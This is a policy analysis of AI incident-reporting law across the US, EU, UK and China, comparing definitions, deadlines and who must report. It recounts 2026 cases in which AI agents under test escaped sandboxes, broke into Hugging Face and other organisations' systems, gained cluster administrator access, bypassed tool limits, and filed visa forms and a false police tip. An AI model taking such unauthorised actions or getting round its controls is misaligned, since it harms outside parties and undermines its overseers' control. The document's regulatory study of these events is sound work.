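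The demand is almost certainly not binding. The executive branch needs a statute before it can penalise a private company for failing to report, and no statute gives the task force that power over AI incidents in general. Ignoring the demand would therefore not in itself be illegal, though a company that stayed silent might break other laws, such as the securities rules. Silence would still be risky, because the federal government is a large customer and can put pressure on companies in other ways.

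"Immediately" is also hard to apply. Hoefer describes another case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard of it in early October. That was fairly quick measured from detection, but the police complained of a delay of about two months. A workable process needs to specify whether the time to report runs from the incident or from its detection.

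Both House bills that set out a reporting process send reports to the Commerce Department, while the White House has put a defence official in charge of designing its process. Developers may be more willing to share security details with the military, but outside researchers and the public will probably learn less from the reports.

### Voluntary practices for control incidents

The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer summarises the two main definitions:

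- A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit its task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.
- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

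A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates in the AI system, and one event can be both. The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This separates models that somebody tricked from models that acted on their own, which need different fixes. But the two will often be hard to tell apart, because agents constantly read text that other people wrote. A company embarrassed by its model would also have a reason to blame an attacker.

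Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs and reconstruct what the agents did. They should then analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This is more than California, New York or Illinois requires in a report. The practices also set up voluntary channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

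Suppose an agent doing ordinary coding work inside an AI company gets past a network restriction and copies some files to an outside server. An engineer stops it an hour later, and nobody is hurt. Under the practices, this is a control incident, and the company should keep the logs and find the cause. But it may lawfully keep the incident to itself. Moran's bill would require a report within seven days. The FRONTIER Act would require one within 72 hours if that hour counted as a loss of control. California would require one only if the episode met the deception clause in its law.

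### The United Kingdom and the OECD

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents either. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, argues that the government should learn of new kinds of harm through reports and not from the news. Some regulators will collect reports in their own sectors, but he finds that these are unlikely to capture the new harms from the most advanced models. The paper recommends that the responsible department:

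1. create a system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI;
2. ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are;
3. build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database.

The first step is the easiest, because a government can order its own departments to report without passing a law. It would cover cases such as an AI system that wrongly stops someone's benefits, but not an escaped agent at a private company.

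The government has since turned to diplomacy. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Even a successful compact would probably leave each country to write its own reporting law, so a British duty seems unlikely before 2028. Meanwhile, a London company that sells a large model in the EU may have to report a serious incident to the AI Office in Brussels but not to the British government.

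In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The paper sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which governments can adapt to their own laws. A country without a reporting duty could use them for a voluntary database, which would make its reports easier to compare with other countries'. But the framework sets no deadline and does not require anyone to file a report, so it cannot supply the reports that most of these countries lack.

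### Whether to legislate now

The best argument for delaying a binding duty is that nobody has yet agreed on what to report. Khan (2026) makes this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, where she critiques OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. "Loss of control" has no accepted measure, and she compares "critical safety incident" to the terms of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. If voluntary reports came first, regulators could base their definitions on real cases.

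However, the cyberattack law also shows the drawback of waiting, because the government has gone those four years without the reports. It may be better to put a workable definition in the statute and let a regulator adjust it, as the FRONTIER Act partly does.

Khan's stronger point is that if Congress displaces state laws before the federal system works, there will be a period with neither. The FRONTIER Act would create such a period. Its ban on state laws would take effect on enactment, since the bill gives it no separate start date, but the under secretary would have up to 180 days to open the channel for federal reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that a court might strike down the bill's disclosure requirements but leave the ban in force.

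GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into and the developers' own disclosures. Under voluntary disclosure, developers shared only what they chose to. Existing legal duties did little better. California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. This supports a broader trigger for reporting, but it also shows the risk of a legislature settling on a definition early and other states copying it.

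*Congress moves at tech pace* gives another reason to act quickly. Today's models often misbehave openly, but developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, so the misbehaviour that remains tends to be harder to see. If so, the next few years may offer the clearest evidence that regulators will get. This prediction could be wrong, but acting on it would impose only a modest burden, since few companies would have to file reports.

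Voluntary arrangements can also end abruptly. The same commentary gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 under an executive order to investigate major hacks. The board had no power to compel evidence, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of American telecoms networks. The task force's reporting process would be equally easy to abolish.

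The arguments for waiting therefore apply much more strongly to the ban on state laws than to the duty to report. Congress could pass the duty now and add one sentence to the FRONTIER Act delaying the ban until the federal office is receiving reports.

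## Incidents in testing and internal use, and close calls

Lawmakers wrote most reporting duties with released products in mind. But the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their own models, and none injured anyone. The laws mostly don't settle whether a developer must report what a model does before release, or whether it must report an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

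### What happened in 2026, and who heard about it

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Who heard, and when | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face and the public, 21 July; the EU's AI Office | Disputed in the EU, none in California |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | April to July | 23–24 July | Two of the organisations, from 27 July; the public, 30 July | None clear |
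| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January | Months later | The public, after the July disclosures | None clear |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems | May | Unclear | The public, from outside researchers, September | Disputed in the EU |
| A Claude model filed 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department, 8 October; the public, 9 October | None clear |
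| A Claude model sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, early October; the public, 9 October | None clear |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a hacking test escaped a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to the tests the next day. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July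 did not understand what that meant.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review records of 141,006 of its test runs, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Because of a misconfiguration, some test machines had internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations as if they were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. By the time it published, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic did not list a regulator among those it had told.

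That review missed the January case, which Anthropic found months later, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. Anthropic says it is less worried about this case than about the other three, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task (SecurityWeek).

The RubyGems episode, which independent researchers revealed, came to light in September, four months after it happened.

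Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action from Anthropic's October report: its models had exploited software flaws to run commands, worked around limits to reach gated data, used link shorteners to get past length limits in their tools, and submitted forms that they should not have. The forms included 20 visa applications and a police tip. In Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026), a State Department official says that the department processed none of the visa applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic already sells. Anthropic had set it to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model's instructions prohibited destructive submissions but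 did not rule out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

Anthropic contacted the government before the White House demanded immediate disclosure. The task force behind that demand held its first formal meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

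Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. OpenAI noticed the break-in after nine days and announced it two days later. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days and told the police less than two weeks later. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have changed little in any of these cases, though a duty to monitor tests might have changed a lot.

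### The Hugging Face case under each law

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests on 20 July. Counting from that day, the present and proposed rules would give these results.

| Rule | Reportable? | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | No, according to state officials | None |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | No, on the same definition | None |
| New York's first version, now repealed | Probably | 23 July |
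| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it covers unreleased models | 25 July |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if an escape from a test is a "loss of control" | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Almost certainly | 27 July |

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before all of these dates. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and a company would have less reason to hurry if its victim had not noticed anything.

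California's answer follows from the wording of SB 53. Because the break-in injured nobody, only the clause on models that deceive their developer could have applied. OpenAI's agents used forbidden channels and got around controls, but that isn't quite the same as deceiving OpenAI. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The state's case on this point was weaker than its answer suggests, because OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The exemption for tests would not have helped OpenAI much, because it covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking skill.

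State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it a mistake that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, and signed SB 53 instead, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 had much the same list of reportable events as New York's first version, including a model autonomously doing something no user requested. The break-in would probably have met that description, but the state would still have had to show that it increased the risk of critical harm.

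SB 53 covers unreleased models, so the fact that this model was unreleased isn't why the law didn't require a report here. The statute defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. If OpenAI's agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the company would have had to report it. The law may not cover a model still in training that has not yet passed 10^26 operations, because it doesn't yet meet the definition of a frontier model.

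OpenAI's legal exposure in California extends beyond SB 53. The state's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)).

### Whether the AI Act covers models before release

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which Bastians and Herbosch think it was required to do. The main doubts about the duty in Article 55 are that the Act's list of serious harms omits hacking and that the duty may not cover models that are not yet on the market.

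The Act's text gives strong support to a developer that does not want to report an incident involving an unreleased model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and it defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these provisions seem to mean that Article 55 does not apply when a developer builds and tests a new model but never places it on the market.

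The first of three main replies is that Article 55 itself requires providers to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, and the recital on incidents also mentions development. A duty limited to released models would make those words nearly pointless. This is a fair argument, but a recital can't override an article, and "development" could refer only to work on a model that later goes on sale.

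The second reply depends on what counts as one model. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whether the work happens before or after release. If OpenAI's research model shared its initial training with a model already on sale in the EU, then on this view it was a stage of that model, and the exclusion for unreleased models would not apply. This is probably the best argument for a duty in many real cases, since developers often make several models from one pre-training run. The argument doesn't cover the first model of a new generation, which regulators would most want to hear about.

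The third reply is that lawmakers excluded research to keep product rules out of the laboratory, so the exclusion shouldn't cover an agent that breaks into another company. Article 2(8) gives this some support, because its exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is not one. Anthropic's test on live web pages is closer to the definition, and Haiku 4.5 was on the market anyway. Even so, a false tip that went to a spam folder is not a serious incident under the Act.

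Signatories to the Code of Practice have a weaker argument that they have no duty to report, because they have promised to report serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches, over a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI has signed, so notifying the AI Office was the sensible choice whatever the Act requires.

By contrast, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems episode, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with the company. Earlier in September the Commission had publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. The Commission hasn't said that OpenAI broke the law, and it would have trouble proving this under the law's present wording. Even if the agents did try to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI says it could not confirm, a failed attempt might not amount to any of the listed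 harms.

Some other rules cover testing more clearly. When a provider tests a high-risk system on real people before selling it, Article 60 of the AI Act requires it to report any serious incident, as it would after release. California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report collisions. Both rules cover tests that are meant to take place in public and that the authority knows about. No equivalent rule covers a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the outside world. In China, a serious enough break-in would be reportable under the cybersecurity rules, whatever the model's status.

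### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including unreleased ones. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. They are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information. New York and Illinois will require similar summaries from January 2027.

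These summaries exist because companies use their strongest models before anyone else does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They propose a single format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code, which also requires companies to manage risks from internal use. Under their proposal, a developer would write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why this is safe. That seems better than a quarterly schedule, under which a model could be used internally for six weeks and reach the public before the state read anything about it.

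A risk summary does not replace an incident report. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company writes about what it has chosen to assess, and the clause does not require it to list what has gone wrong. In OpenAI's case, a summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned that agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, but only if the team that saw this had first told the people who understood the risks.

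Such documents can still reveal close calls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an Anthropic risk report describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company closed the gap the same day. Nobody stole the weights or reached customer data. California's law doesn't cover this. The first version of New York's law did list unauthorised use of a frontier model, though the state would have had to consider whether two weeks of use by a few contractors gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

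### Whether to require reports of near misses

The main argument for requiring near-miss reports is that near misses are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. A regulator that hears only about deaths may wait years for its first report on frontier models, and that first incident may be very bad. Near-miss reports would have given it at least half a dozen cases in 2026 alone.

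Regulators are also unlikely to learn of near misses inside a company in other ways. When a plane hits a bird, several people may report it. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, reports from air traffic staff made up 7 percent of the American aviation regulator's records of such collisions and added information to another 7 percent. But if an engineer stops an AI agent that has escaped a test, the only people who know may be the engineer and colleagues, who have little reason to tell a regulator.

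GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes the most complete case for a broader duty. Its September 2026 brief has seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what.
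5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The brief points out that the EU, which did receive a notice about Hugging Face, does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. OpenAI voluntarily let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, but GovAI considers that such inquiries left important questions open because their scope was limited.

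The recommendations on attribution and data may matter more than they seem to. The dispute over RubyGems is largely about what the agents were trying to do, and no legal definition can settle that without evidence. The recommendations would also be fairly cheap to follow, because a developer can keep logs without deciding whether an event was serious. Independent investigations are much more expensive, so "sufficiently serious" would need a definition, which is the same problem the present laws have.

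The best-known objection to near-miss reporting is that the term is vague. Almost any mistake by an AI model could have caused harm in some circumstances. The federal agencies' voluntary definition of a control near miss depends on a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and two engineers could easily disagree in good faith about what counts as one. It isn't settled which of the 2026 cases were near misses. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an automated database of AI incidents, classes Claude's break-ins as an incident because the models did get into other organisations' systems. Under California's definition, the break-ins are close calls at most, since no one was injured.

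Lawmakers can reduce this problem by listing events instead of describing risks. A company can check its logs for an event such as "an agent gained access to a computer system outside its test environment without authorisation". Such a list would miss new kinds of failure, but a regulator could update it. A test based on risk also has a precedent. Under US law, manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions of medical devices, and they have managed to apply that test for decades, if not always well.

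If developers had to report only incidents involving outside systems, there would be few enough reports for a small office to read. Anthropic's three July cases involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, and it could have covered them in three reports. The number of reports would be unmanageable if developers had to report every run in which a model tried a forbidden shortcut, because models under test look for shortcuts all the time. The medical device database shows the risk of a broad duty, since it holds many incomplete reports of malfunctions that hurt nobody.

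The most serious objection is that requiring companies to report what they know gives them a reason to know less. Anthropic found its July cases because it went back through its logs after reading about OpenAI. Under a duty to report near misses, backed by fines, a lawyer might have advised against the search, or at least questioned the need to examine so many runs. A developer that never looked would have had nothing to report and would have seemed safer. Carmakers face the same incentive when they decide how much crash data their cars should send.

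Protection for candid reports can reduce this incentive but can't remove it, because a company that doesn't search also avoids bad publicity. Requiring developers to look would address the problem more directly. The EU's Code does this in part by requiring signatories to track incidents, but it requires data on near misses only if they are probably connected to a serious incident. A duty to report near misses would probably do more harm than good without a duty to monitor. If companies had both duties, a regulator could ask one that reports nothing how it has been checking.

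In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules for all of model development. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier.

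Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), suggests that the request may also serve OpenAI's commercial interests, because large companies may be able to absorb the costs while their competitors may not. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have required a lot of engineering work and delayed its research. Kimura's worry is reasonable for the monitoring and security rules, and it would matter most for a start-up that trains one very large model. It is a weak argument against reporting, since writing a short report after an escape costs little.

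The weakness of OpenAI's proposal is its definition of a serious incident, which covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" brings in some near misses, and the definition fits both the Hugging Face break-in and Claude's entry into other organisations' systems. It leaves out the visa applications and the false police tip, because filling in a public form doesn't get past any security controls. It also leaves out conduct that affects only the developer's own systems. OpenAI would therefore not have had to report the part of the July incident in which its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

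## When several companies and several laws are involved

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had trained the model, set up the agents and run the test, so it was clear which company should report. More often, three different organisations do these jobs, and the person hurt belongs to none of them. The company that trained the model may have logs of the inputs and outputs. The company that built a product on the model knows how the product uses it. The organisation that uses the product sees the result, and the injured person may not know that AI was involved.

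### Who reports in the European Union

The AI Act gives the main reporting duty to the provider of a high-risk system, but deployers must report too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The authority should therefore hear about the incident from two companies. A provider that would prefer not to report has to consider that its customer must also notify the authority, whereas developers in California don't face such a notice from their customers.

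If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties and must file the full report itself. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as out of reach once it has failed to answer for 24 hours. When the reporting deadline is two days, the deployer then has about a day to write a report without the provider's technical records. The deployer doesn't have to take over if the provider answers promptly but denies that the incident is serious.

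Deployers also have a duty that can apply before anyone is hurt. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. This is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to report near misses. The duty doesn't cover a near miss that happened because the deployer, such as a hospital, ignored the instructions.

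Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says deployers' duties and providers' incident reporting both begin when the postponed high-risk rules start to apply. This supports the reading that nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, this happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore have to report serious incidents itself. The chatbot's maker must then help, for example with documentation and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Any chatbot company can put that prohibition in its terms, and an employer that ignored it would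 have to investigate incidents without the company's help.

When a provider builds a high-risk system on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. A sensible agreement would include a deadline for the model's maker to hand over logs after an incident and a contact who can be reached at night.

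The reports can still go to different authorities. If a company sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model, it reports to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, while the employer using the tool reports to its national authority. The national authority must notify the Commission, so the Commission should eventually receive both accounts.

### Who reports in the United States

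The California, New York and Illinois laws require only frontier developers to report incidents. If an AI agent running a warehouse crane breaks a worker's arm, these laws don't require the warehouse to tell the state or the developer, although it may have to file a workplace accident report. If the warehouse doesn't tell the developer, the developer may never learn enough to form a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred, and no deadline starts. A developer could require its business customers to report injuries to it, but it has little reason to if it would rather not know. American law can also put a reporting duty on users, as the FDA's medical device rule does by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

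Members of the public have no duty to report, but they can do so. The three states must accept their reports, though officials don't have to read them. In the EU, people can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act, and the AI Office can use its investigative powers in response to a complaint. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, so a rejected applicant should know that one was involved. Complaints to the company can matter more, because under NHTSA's crash order and the FDA's device rule, information from any source can start the company's reporting deadline.

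### Open models, altered models and unidentified agents

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then has no logs, can't cut off a user and may hear of a death only from the news. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover high-risk systems, so a company that sells a hiring tool built on an open model must report like any other provider. If a criminal runs the model privately, nobody is likely to report except perhaps the developer, if it learns that its model was involved.

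Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, makes it harder to tell who must report. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. If a small firm does this and somebody uses the result to hurt people, the firm has no duty to report under Article 55. The original developer arguably does, since its model indirectly led to the harm, but it could reply that the modified model is no longer its own. American state law leaves the same doubt, because the fine-tuner isn't a frontier developer and the original developer has to report only on its own models.

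The hardest case is an agent that nobody can trace. At first, nobody could trace the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The victim may have to report under cybersecurity or data protection law, but AI law puts the duty on the developer, which may not know that the agent is its own. The AI Act requires a deployer that can't reach the provider to report in its place, but this rule doesn't apply to victims. An authority that received a victim's report could ask the few large developers to search their logs, as Anthropic voluntarily searched its own in July.

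### Other laws that the same event can set off

If an AI system exposes, alters or destroys personal data, the GDPR may require a report within 72 hours. The organisation that decides how to use the data, usually the deployer, is responsible for reporting. A vendor that only processes the data for that organisation must tell it about the breach without undue delay. The duty applies to breaches of security, so a chatbot that shows one customer another's address has probably caused a reportable breach. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for somebody may break other parts of the GDPR, but it has not caused a breach of security.

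The EU's NIS2 Directive on network security mainly covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers operators that a member state has designated as critical, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited flaws could apply if attackers were using a flaw in an AI agent to take over its users' computers.

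Merken and Scarcella note that US companies in healthcare and finance have duties under federal statutes in addition to the securities and state breach rules. Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, a hospital must tell patients and the health department about a leak of patient data. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI by hiding known weaknesses, so a reassuring public statement can create a legal problem even when no report is due. The 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure will require reports within 72 hours once its rules are final.

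Ordinary product safety law matters mostly for AI built into physical products, such as talking toys. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, though they may first take up to ten working days to investigate.

### The AI Act's exceptions

To prevent duplicate reports, *Article 73* of the AI Act limits the provider's report to breaches of fundamental rights when the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers are "subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. The European Commission's draft treats CER, NIS2 and DORA as equivalent. In its example, the provider of software that decides where to cut the power would still have to report under the AI Act if the software systematically chose low-income areas.

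A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes this exception as covering whole sectors, as the draft largely does. The Act's wording is narrower, because it depends on whether the provider itself is covered by an equivalent law. An electricity company that builds its own control software is subject to NIS2, so it qualifies. A software firm that sells the same tool to electricity companies may not be subject to NIS2, in which case the Act's wording would require it to report every serious incident. The draft is inconsistent, because elsewhere it says that a provider that learns of a customer's NIS2 report should treat the event as a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible. A software firm that isn't itself covered by an equivalent law would be wise to report.

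Providers of AI in lifts and toys have no such exception, so they may have to report the same incident twice unless the Commission settles the overlap differently.

### The deadlines compared

The table covers laws already enacted, starting with the shortest deadlines.

| Law | Deadline runs from | First report due | Recipient | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Awareness | 1, 2 or 4 hours | Sector regulator and police, or cyberspace office | 30 days after resolution |
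| EU, financial firms (DORA) | Classifying the incident as major | 4 hours, and within 24 hours of awareness | Financial supervisor | 1 month after an interim report |
| EU, network security (NIS2) | Awareness | 24 hours, then 72 | National cybersecurity team or authority | 1 month after the 72-hour report |
| EU, critical entities (CER) | Awareness | 24 hours | National authority | 1 month later, where relevant |
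| EU, digital products (Cyber Resilience Act) | Awareness | 24 hours, then 72 | National cybersecurity team and EU cybersecurity agency | 14 days after a fix, or 1 month after the 72-hour report |
| China, dangerous security defects | Discovery | 24 hours | Authority in charge | None |
| US, consumer products | Information suggesting a substantial hazard | 24 hours | CPSC | No fixed date |
| EU, personal data (GDPR) | Awareness | 72 hours | Data protection authority | No fixed date |
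| US, critical infrastructure (not yet in effect) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | Cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Updates until resolved |
| Illinois, frontier models (from 2027) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | None |
| New York, frontier models (from 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
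| EU, high-risk AI (from December 2027) | Awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | No fixed date |
| EU, general-purpose models (under the Code) | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | 60 days after resolution |
| EU, medical devices | Awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days | National device authority | After the investigation |
| US, listed companies | Deciding that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public, through a securities filing | Amendment when facts emerge |
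| US, automated vehicles | Notice from any source | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Update after new facts |
| California, automated vehicles in commercial use | As for NHTSA | As for NHTSA | California DMV | As for NHTSA |
| US, device manufacturers | Any employee's awareness | 5 work days or 30 days | FDA | Supplement within 30 days of new facts |
| US, hospitals, for devices | Medical staff's awareness | 10 work days | Manufacturer, FDA or both | Annual summary |
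| California, frontier models | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| US, health records (HIPAA) | Discovery | 60 days, for 500 or more people | Health department and patients | None |
| EU, general product safety | Knowledge of a serious accident | Without undue delay | National authorities | None |
| China, unlawful AI content | Discovery | None fixed | Cyberspace office | None |

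California, New York and Illinois also require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger.

When a deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. A listed American company has four business days to file a report on a material incident, but those days start only when it decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but its filing may still come later than a European report with a 15-day limit.

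### The planned entry point for reports in Europe

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would report once, and the portal would pass the report to every authority entitled to it. The proposal is in a different bill from the one that postponed the high-risk rules, although both are called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the bill. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, the bill would cover NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER, the Cyber Resilience Act and the rules on electronic identity.

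It would not cover the AI Act, as Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the European technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asks lawmakers to add the Act. That seems right, since an AI incident that leaks data would otherwise need separate filings.

A single reporting portal would reduce duplicate data entry more than the work of deciding what each law requires. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2 would keep its existing rules on what triggers a report, what it must contain and when it is due. The proposal would change the GDPR, however, so that a company had to report a breach only if it posed a high risk to people, and had 96 hours to do so instead of 72, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

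Several member states rejected an EU reporting portal, citing its complexity and the risk to information systems and national security (Agence Europe, *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*). The security concern is reasonable, because a database of every serious weakness reported in Europe would be a valuable target for attackers. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden proposed that ENISA instead run a website with information about the reporting duties (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026).

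The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Each country would have its own entry point, and the EU would have only an information point. A company with an incident in five countries could therefore still have to report through five portals, though the Council also wants to make cross-border notification easier. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

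### A worked example: a hospital's faulty assistant

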